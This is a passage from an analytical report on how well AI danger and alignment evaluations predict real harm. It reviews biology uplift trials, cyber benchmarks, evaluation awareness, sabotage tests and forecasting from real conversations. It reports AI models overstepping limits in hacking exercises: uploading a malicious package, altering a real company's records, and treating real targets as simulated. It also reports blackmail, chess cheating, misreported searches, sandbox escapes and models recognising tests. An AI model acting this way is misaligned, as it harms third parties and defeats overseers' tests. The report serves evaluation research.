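| US Executive Order 14409 | A classified cyber benchmark and threshold; participation voluntary | None published | Officials "develop and maintain" it, with no public review |
| China GB/T 45654-2025 | Vocabulary, test method, size of question banks and pass marks | Coverage of 31 listed risks; no check against outcomes in use | Review generally at least every five years |
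| UK AISI plan | Nothing yet; best practice may inform later standards | Not yet specified | AISI develops it with industry and other governments |

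## Do dangerous-capability evaluations measure danger?

Most AI rules let developers choose their own tests, so how well the rules protect people depends on how well those tests measure danger. Two of the main dangers they test for are help with biological or chemical weapons and skill at hacking. On many of these tests, models now match or beat human experts. These scores alone don't show that a model would help someone do serious harm, and there is more evidence linking scores to harm for cyber tests than for biology tests.

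### From a score to a claim about harm

The claim that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon depends on a chain of five links:

1. A threat scenario: who wants to do harm, with what resources and by what route.
2. A limiting skill: the ability this attacker lacks, without which the attempt fails.
3. A proxy task: something safe that calls on the same skill.
4. A score: how well the model does on the proxy task, given a certain amount of elicitation.
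5. A pass mark: the score at which a developer or regulator acts.

Anthropic uses two threat scenarios for biological and chemical weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2 in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

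The evidence varies across the links in the novice scenario. The scenario itself rests on expert judgement, and experts disagree. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, which found that experts differ widely in how they rate the biological threat from AI.

Many people think the limiting skill is tacit knowledge, the know-how that scientists pick up in the lab from someone experienced. Before 2026, public studies had tested this only in small or short laboratory trials, often with ten people or fewer.

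Testers can't ethically ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they need a proxy task. A common one is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about problems in laboratory work. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest checking whether a proxy predicts performance on other, similar tasks. As an example of strong prediction, they give an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, meaning the proxy explains more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the other task. That threshold is low, and a proxy that met it would still have predicted performance only on another safe task.

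The evidence is strongest for the score, because anyone with access to the model and the questions can rerun the test. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that a leading model beat 94% of expert virologists on the virology test.

The pass mark has the least evidence behind it, because experts have not agreed how much help to a novice is too much. Developers also have to decide what to do when they doubt a test that a model has failed. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test used simulated people as targets and appeared saturated, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative. Both doubts are reasonable, but Anthropic knew about the simulated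 people before it ran the test and could have decided in advance how to interpret a high score, as toxicologists do before a main trial.

### What reviews of benchmarks have found

Weak links of this kind are common in AI testing. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts coded the 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models. About 78% of these papers defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Only 16% of the papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

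Of the papers reviewed, 53.4% gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it should. That figure is generous because it includes papers that only suggested their design captured what users want. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. These percentages are approximate because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. Most of the benchmarks did not test dangerous capabilities, and the search stopped at 2024.

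*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Only 38% based their definitions or proxies on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. About 81% tested only for risks that researchers already knew, 68% relied on single exchanges with the model, and 79% reduced safety mainly to a pass or fail rate. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished more serious harms from less serious ones, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their severity scale.

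The review also shows how far a failure rate can be from people's exposure to harm. It multiplies the two quantities that matter:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries that ask for this kind of content.

Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 80.6% of those about violence and extremism, so it failed about nine times as often on violence. Requests about violence were also about 16 times as common in a large collection of real conversations. Multiplying the review's figures gives one unrefused request in about 90,000 queries for self-harm and one in about 650 for violence, which is roughly 140 times as frequent. (The review prints a higher figure for violence, which doesn't match its own inputs.) The same calculation isn't possible for biological weapons, because nobody knows how many people would try to make one or how often the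 model's help would determine the outcome.

Some scoring rules give good scores to a model that gives the same answer every time. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audited four benchmarks for AI agents, including R-Judge, which asks a model whether a record of an agent's actions is safe. Answering "unsafe" every time beat five of the models. The paper warns against relying on F1, which combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct. F1 gives no credit for recognising a safe record. If half the records are unsafe, answering "unsafe" every time scores about 0.67 out of 1 (2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1)).

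### Novices in a laboratory

An uplift study, which gives an AI model to some people and not to others, can test whether a model that scores high on written questions also helps novices. Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public uplift study in a physical laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked there for eight weeks (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

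The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the leading AI models, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked alone on five tasks. They were given goals but no instructions. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) represented the core of the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had made them.

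Four people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the difference only 36% of the time.

Other results favoured the AI group. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More of them also reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their planned comparison.

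The trial also tested assumptions about which skill limits novices. The organisers had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends heavily on tacit knowledge, but more than half of those without AI managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were harder than expected. Subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. If specialists misjudge which steps stop a novice, a test based on their judgement may measure the wrong skill.

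Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, ran a similar comparison on written and computer-based biology tasks. Their 57 novices used several of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. On the virology test, novices averaged 0.051 without AI and 0.277 with it, above the experts' 0.222.

| | Written and computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
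|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time allowed | Up to 13 hours on the longest tasks | Eight weeks |
| Success without AI | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the core tasks |
| Success with AI | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed the core tasks |
| Success rate with AI ÷ rate without | About 3.4 | About 1.4 for a typical task (0.74 to 2.62) |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The ratio of success rates is about 3.4, still above the upper end of the laboratory study's interval. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and only ten people answered most of the written questions. Even so, the written tests probably overstated how much mid-2025 models helped novices in the laboratory.

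Hong and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Second, novices may fail to draw out the information the model can provide. The written study supports the second reason, since models working alone often beat novices using them. On a molecular biology test, a model alone scored 0.492 and novices with AI scored 0.253. But more practice might not have closed the gap. In the laboratory, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

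None of this shows that current models are safe. The trial ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating its newest model as capable of giving a novice meaningful help. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose reporting uplift as a single ratio:

*U* = performance of people with AI ÷ performance of people without it.

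They give *U* ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety tester, and want trials large enough to detect such an effect 95% of the time. The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show the absolute size of the change. *U* is 5 whether AI raises the number of successful novices per 1,000 from 1 to 5 or from 100 to 500. A regulator would need the two success rates as well as the ratio.

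Large trials take too long to repeat for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore suggest using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then estimating a new model's uplift from its scores. The idea is sound, but it requires trial results from many models, and so far only one large laboratory trial has been run.

### Hacking tests and real software

A cyber test can come much closer to the harm, because a tester can give a model a copy of real software with a real flaw and see whether it breaks in, without hurting anyone. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says practical hacking tests are valuable for judging whether a model can create expert-level attacks, but warns that question-and-answer tests alone may not reflect an attacker's more advanced skills.

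In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because it considered the model's hacking abilities dangerous. The research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence for that decision in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It separated two skills an attacker needs: finding a flaw in software, and building an exploit, which uses the flaw to take control or cause damage.

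The evidence was strong for exploits. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into an index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. One of the benchmarks, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in Chrome, and leaves the standard protections on. A model that gets full marks on one of these flaws has built most of what a real attacker would need. But the test describes the flaw to the model, so it doesn't measure whether the model can find one.

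Epoch AI had no flaw-finding benchmark that could still distinguish between the best models, so it counted the serious flaws in real software that 21 notable organisations recorded after gaining access to Mythos Preview. The count was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, and organisations find more flaws when they search harder, whatever tool they use.

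One case suggests that earlier tools were already good. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had reportedly checked their code with several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world, so this result is weak evidence about ordinary software. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that its advantage over earlier models probably lay more in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better.

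To measure the improvement properly, someone would have to give an older model the same code, budget and staff. The laboratory trial had such a comparison group, but Anthropic's programme did not, because its purpose was to fix software.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on complete simulated attacks with many steps. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, while every other model had failed all ten. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. The results therefore don't establish whether it could attack a bank with a good security team.

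### How a fixed test changes

An AI test can come to measure something different within months, even if its questions stay the same. By contrast, the same toxicity test on water fleas can be used for decades, because the fleas respond to a poison in 2026 much as they did in 1998.

#### Elicitation

A model's score depends on the tools, time and number of attempts that the tester allows. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds 10% of the time on a single attempt will succeed at least once in 16 attempts 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). A danger threshold of 50% would therefore stop this model if it were scored on 16 attempts but not if it were scored on one. Epoch AI's list of benchmarks includes both kinds of scoring. Some benchmarks count only the first attempt, while OpenAI's simulated networks require only one success in 16. The single-attempt score is more relevant when defenders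 would catch an attacker after one failure, and the 16-attempt score is more relevant when the attacker can keep trying unnoticed.

Better tools and larger budgets also bring out abilities that a model already had. A rule that fixed the tools and budget in 2024 would keep results comparable from year to year, but might increasingly understate what an attacker could do.

Errors in a test can make a threshold score impossible to reach. In ExploitGym, models try to take control of software through 898 real flaws, but its developers estimate that only 60% to 70% of the flaws allow this. If a regulator restricted only models that scored above 75%, no model would be restricted.

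#### Saturation

A test is saturated when the best models score too high for it to distinguish between them. Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, quickly became saturated. *Section 3*, part of an online digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89% on 35 of the challenges, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. Anthropic no longer considers the test informative enough about the most advanced models.

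Some observers argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because both had nearly saturated the benchmarks then available. Others had compared GPT-5.5 with an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Newer, harder tests later showed a large gap between the two models.

Replacing old tests with recent ones helps less than one might expect, because many recent ones are already saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation. These included 54.5% of the benchmarks more than five years old and 42.9% of those less than two years old.

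#### Contamination

A benchmark is contaminated when a model has seen its questions or answers during training, so that the model's score partly reflects memory. Two coding tests show how quickly contamination and other faults can ruin a benchmark. Neither test measures a dangerous capability directly, but OpenAI tracks progress in autonomous coding under the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks.

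OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after experienced programmers had checked its 500 problems. In each problem, a model must fix a bug in real open-source software. OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark on 23 February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. Auditors had examined 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many tests rejected correct solutions, for example because the model had not guessed the name that the original programmer gave to a piece of code. All three of the leading models that OpenAI tested could also reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory.

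OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the test's 731 public tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. It did so on 8 July, less than five months after making the recommendation, according to *SWE-Bench Pro Is Broken. So Is Your Procurement Logic* (2026), a blog post by the software company Hyrax. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' own records, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

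Tests that reject correct work make a model look weaker than it is, while lenient tests and memorised answers make it look stronger, and these errors don't neatly cancel out. A model that solved every sound task in SWE-Bench Pro and failed every broken one would have scored about 70%. The top score was 80.3%, which suggests that the best model passed some broken tasks through lenient grading, lucky guesses or knowledge of the answer.

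A law that named SWE-Bench Pro in February would have needed amending by July. No law required the test, but it stayed in use out of habit, and Anthropic's September report on Mythos 5.1 still has a section for the test's results.

### What high and low scores can show

The tests are still useful despite these problems. If a model builds a working exploit for real software, and didn't just remember the answer, it has shown that it can do so, whatever the flaws in the rest of the benchmark. A failure is much weaker evidence, because poor elicitation or evaluation awareness could explain it. A high score on a practical hacking test is therefore a good reason to take precautions, but dropping them because of a low score would be hard to justify.

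A high score on a written biology test shows that the model has the knowledge, but the laboratory trial suggests that a novice may gain little from that knowledge. A low score after serious elicitation is more reassuring, because a model that can't answer questions about laboratory work is unlikely to be able to help someone do it. These tests were therefore most useful while models still did badly on them.

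Developers can still use a high score as a reason for caution without treating it as proof of danger. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop biological weapons. This was a sensible use of imperfect tests. Safeguards also block some legitimate work, as Anthropic acknowledges of its filters for hacking requests, so a false alarm does some harm, but much less than releasing a dangerous model unprotected.

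The approach becomes less useful once every leading model sets off the alarm. Developers then have to decide, on thinner evidence, whether a model has reached the next threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an independent assessment of the September decision, points out how much the decision depends on labor-intensive evaluations. These evaluations may resemble the threat more closely than written questions do, but they are also the hardest to repeat for each new model.

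## Do alignment evaluations predict how a model will behave in use?

Alignment evaluations test for harmful behaviour that nobody asked for, such as deception, sabotage or ignoring the limits of a task. OpenAI has forecast common chatbot misbehaviour before release with moderate success. There is much less evidence that tests predict rare, serious misbehaviour. In 2026, Anthropic's audits did not predict that its models would attack real organisations.

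### A test for sabotage

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how Britain's AI Security Institute tested four models for a tendency to sabotage AI safety research. The testers built each situation by choosing the goal of the research, the method, whether the research would change the tested model itself, and whether the model worked alone or with a user. For example, they might ask a model to write training data that would weaken its own tendency to preserve itself.

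Another AI model, the evaluator, plays the user and invents the output of every command the tested model runs. If the tested model refuses or expresses suspicion, the evaluator can go back and try a different approach. A grading model then looks for sabotage in the transcripts, and the testers report how often it occurred.

The score also depends on how testers count repeated attempts. Suppose the evaluator goes back twice, for three attempts in total, and the model says it suspects a test only on the first. That run scores 0 if testers count only the last attempt, 1 if they count suspicion on any attempt, and one third if they average all three. Souly and colleagues used all three scoring methods.

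The testers found no sabotage by Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. The grader flagged some runs, but when people read a sample of them, every flag was a false alarm. Without any real sabotage to check against, the testers could not learn how much the grader would miss.

### Why a tendency is harder to measure than an ability

A single success proves an ability, but a tendency is a rate, which depends on the situations a model meets:

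rate in use = sum over all situations of (how common the situation is × how often the model misbehaves in it).

An alignment evaluation estimates how often a model misbehaves in a few situations, but evaluators usually don't know how common those situations are in use. A hypothetical model might blackmail someone in 20% of runs of a scenario that arises once in 10 million conversations, and lie about having checked a source in 1% of all conversations. Over 10 million conversations, the expected totals are 0.2 cases of blackmail and 100,000 lies. The blackmail test would produce the more alarming score, but it wouldn't measure how often the model lies about checking sources.

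Small details of a situation can also change the result. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more in one scenario when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A model may also underperform on a task when a tester changes only how the task is framed.

Testers also need a definition of the behaviour. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) criticises a study of models that cheat at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, which is clearly cheating. But the study also defined cheating to include unexpected moves, reasoning that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Such a move could just be a bad one. "Deception" has the same problem, because a false statement may be a mistake.

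The most harmful behaviour may be rare. If a model behaves well in all of *n* independent runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as about 3/*n* (with 95% confidence). A model that behaves well in 300 runs could therefore still misbehave in about 1% of such cases, even if the test matches real use perfectly.

### Do models recognise tests?

During a retrieval task in 2024, Claude 3 Opus suggested that someone had inserted a passage "as a joke or to test if I was paying attention". *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) recounts this and the more systematic work that followed. In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Random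 guessing would score 0.5. The best model scored 0.83 overall, and scores reached 0.95 on transcripts of AI agents at work.

Other researchers count how often a model says, unprompted, that it might be in a test. In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet do this in up to a third of runs. Later that year, Anthropic reported that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had risen from 20% to 80% during training. These counts miss any suspicion that a model doesn't state, so *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of six models. In all six, a simple classifier could use that activity to separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7. This doesn't show that the models act on the information.

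Li and colleagues repeated the transcript experiment with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than their predecessors. Every judge was biased toward classifying transcripts written by Claude models as real use, so a study's result depends partly on which models wrote its transcripts. Using one fixed set of questions for all models also understated some scores by up to 0.08. That is large compared with the 0.13 gap between the best and worst models, so small differences between models or studies mean little.

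Souly and colleagues separated two possible signs that a model is being tested, an unrealistic environment and an unusual task. When they ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulation, models asked to pick the test from a pair of transcripts did little better than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time. The sabotage scenarios still looked more like tests than real work did. Testers can't fix this by making the environment more realistic, because the task itself is rare in real use. This may not matter if a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use.

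Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder, partly because models more often distinguish tests from real use.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way to avoid artificial scenarios is to start from things people have really asked. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user's message. The unreleased model writes the next reply. A grading model counts how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour occurs, and the researchers use these rates as forecasts. After release, they apply the same grader to real conversations and compare the results with the forecasts.

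The simulated conversations were much harder to recognise as tests than conventional evaluations were. When asked directly, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of conventional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was close to the rate for real ones.

Recognition this accurate could badly distort the results of a conventional test. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10% of the cases it took to be real and never in those it took to be tests. If it recognised tests as well as GPT-5.2 did, it would misbehave in about 0.1% of test runs and 9.5% of real conversations. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.2 behaves this way. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which altering the internal activity linked to recognising tests changed models' behaviour on safety tests.

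OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results, although they had updated the method after the model's release. When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 84% of the time. On the subset that OpenAI's older test also covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the older test 54%, barely better than chance.

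Predicting the actual rates was harder. The researchers had registered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat an assumption of no change from the previous model, but the results did not support it. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but not on average. When rates changed substantially, it did better in 8 of 11 cases. The forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 across releases, but a forecast of no change would also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others.

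The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the true figure was 35.2. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

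Two limits are harder to remove. The same grader scores the forecast and the outcome, so if it misses some kind of deception, the forecast and outcome can agree perfectly and both be wrong. The method is also poor at finding rare failures. A simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million, but that failure would happen about 100 times in a billion real conversations.

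The forecasts that OpenAI compared with results after release covered chat, not agents working on code or company systems. To study agents, Williams and colleagues simulated coding sessions by OpenAI staff. GPT-5.4 could not distinguish the simulated sessions from real ones and misbehaved at similar rates in both, though reproducing the rates of a model already in use is easier than predicting those of a new one. The researchers also used the method to forecast rates for GPT-5.5 before its release.

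Outside researchers or auditors could do a rougher version of the same check with public conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with a collection from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's private data.

### Training on the test

A developer can lower a model's test score without making the model much safer, just as cigarette makers used ventilated filters to lower test readings without making cigarettes much safer. Kutasov and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, deliberately tried to do this. They used three scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

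The researchers generated thousands of similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 responses that resisted the temptation. The rate fell only to 15%, but it fell to about 3% when the training responses also included ethical reasoning. That was a sevenfold improvement on the test, yet training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

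They then trained the model on quite different data, conversations in which it advises a user facing an ethical dilemma. This improved the test score by the same amount with about a twenty-eighth as much data, and it also improved the audit results. A good test score can therefore reflect either a real change in the model or a narrow one. To tell which, a tester needs to know what the developer trained on, or needs a test that the developer has never used.

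Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the test-like scenarios. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was also one of the four models that showed no sabotage in the British tests. Its training may have contributed to this result, since some of the training scenarios involved sabotage.

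The separate audits can also become targets if a company keeps choosing training data by its effect on audit results. The experiments used mostly small and mid-sized models, so the results may differ for the largest ones.

### When the simulation was real

Researchers usually worry that a model will behave better when it suspects a test. It may also behave worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises. The company later found a fourth case. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the exercises connected.

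Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target, which had almost the same name, and downloaded and changed the real company's user records. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its exercise impossible and tried to abandon it, but a fault prevented the model from stopping, and it then broke into an unrelated system.

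Anthropic at first thought these cases were closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* revised that view in September. Researchers had shown fresh copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only about 1% of its steps.

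The researchers also replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to uploading the package. When they added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that it might be in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in about 45%, as before. When they stated explicitly that the host was on the live internet, the model did not upload the package by that route. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

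The incidents exposed a gap in Anthropic's testing, which had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic had also tested two versions of Mythos 5, one of which had extra training in respecting boundaries. The version without that training scored slightly worse, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, so the tests did not settle which version to choose. Anthropic released the version without the training because employees found it more usable. It now considers removing the training a mistake.

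The incidents do not show how these models behave in ordinary use. The models were told to attack something, and Anthropic had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. There were only seven runs, chosen because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often such failures happen. One missed failure also doesn't show how many others the audits catch. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case that a configuration error can't explain, in which the British institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

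Anthropic then recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every such run, the model had said that at least part of the situation was fake, which was true in the simulation. The test therefore can't distinguish a model that would stop if the victims were real from one that would persuade itself to continue. The scenario was also written after the incident, so it reproduced the behaviour rather than predicting it.

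### Lessons from ape language

Summerfield and colleagues, all at Britain's AI Security Institute, compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers picked out impressive signs and overlooked the rest. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange with a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the animal.

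The paper finds similar faults in work on AI: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear ideas of what counts as scheming, and exaggerated conclusions. In the well-known blackmail scenario, for example, the researchers closed off other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under strong pressure. The result shows that the model can resort to blackmail, but not how often it would do so in less contrived circumstances.

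A menacing story can also make ordinary behaviour look sinister. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between them. Summerfield and colleagues argue that some shutdown tests have the same structure, because they tell a model both to finish a task at all costs and to switch itself off. A control with a harmless story would show how much of the result comes from conflicting instructions.

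Researchers who defend this work accept that any claim about how often a model misbehaves needs controls, but they point out that stress tests have a different purpose. If a developer implies that its model never blackmails anyone, one counterexample refutes that claim, however contrived it is. That is a good defence of publishing such results, but it doesn't help a regulator who wants to use the blackmail rate to measure risk.

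The two sides disagree more sharply about whether to describe models in mental terms. Summerfield and colleagues object to saying that a model "knows" it is being evaluated just because it can tell transcripts of evaluations from transcripts of ordinary use. An image classifier can tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones without knowing where its own computer is. Defenders of mental terms reply that nobody can define strategic deception without referring to beliefs, and that a model can play a character that has beliefs.

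Later evidence partly answers the objection about awareness. In the British sabotage tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, and it was referring to its own situation rather than someone else's transcript. But Anthropic's change of mind about the hacking incidents supports the paper's caution. The company admitted it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

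The British institute's sabotage study also adopted several practices the critics wanted. It compared safety research with ordinary research, removed the threat to the model in some versions, and had people check the cases the grader flagged.

### What would count as validation

Toxicologists check a new test on reference chemicals, whose effects are already known. The closest equivalent for alignment is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to exploit flaws in its tasks carried out the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

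This is encouraging because the researchers had planted a general habit of cheating, not the attack itself. But Mythos 5 was one of the eight models with a perfect score, even though it had already attacked outsiders in reality, which is a related kind of bad behaviour.

One planted model is also far too few. If a test catches one out of one, its true detection rate for such models could still be as low as 5% (with 95% confidence). Catching 20 out of 20 would raise that lower limit to 86%. The set should include both mild and blatant cases, and the testers should not know which models are planted. Even then, a model trained to misbehave may do so more openly than one that developed the behavior by accident.

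Agreement between independent tests would be another kind of evidence. The table shows results for eight Claude models on two of Anthropic's new tests. One is the simulated hacking exercise, and the other is a set of coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the closed environment it was supposed to stay in.

| Model | Severe harm in the hacking exercise | Attempted to leave the sandbox |
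|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two tests' rankings of the eight models have a correlation of zero, although Mythos 5 does badly on both. Mythos 5.1 comes first on one test and third from last on the other. With so few models, the disagreement could be chance, and Anthropic warns against relying on the exact order. The tests may also measure different tendencies, in which case a single "alignment score" would be more misleading than informative. When tests agree, it could be partly because they share the same flaws. Anthropic and the British institute both use versions of an auditing tool called Petri, so its mistakes could affect both sets of results.

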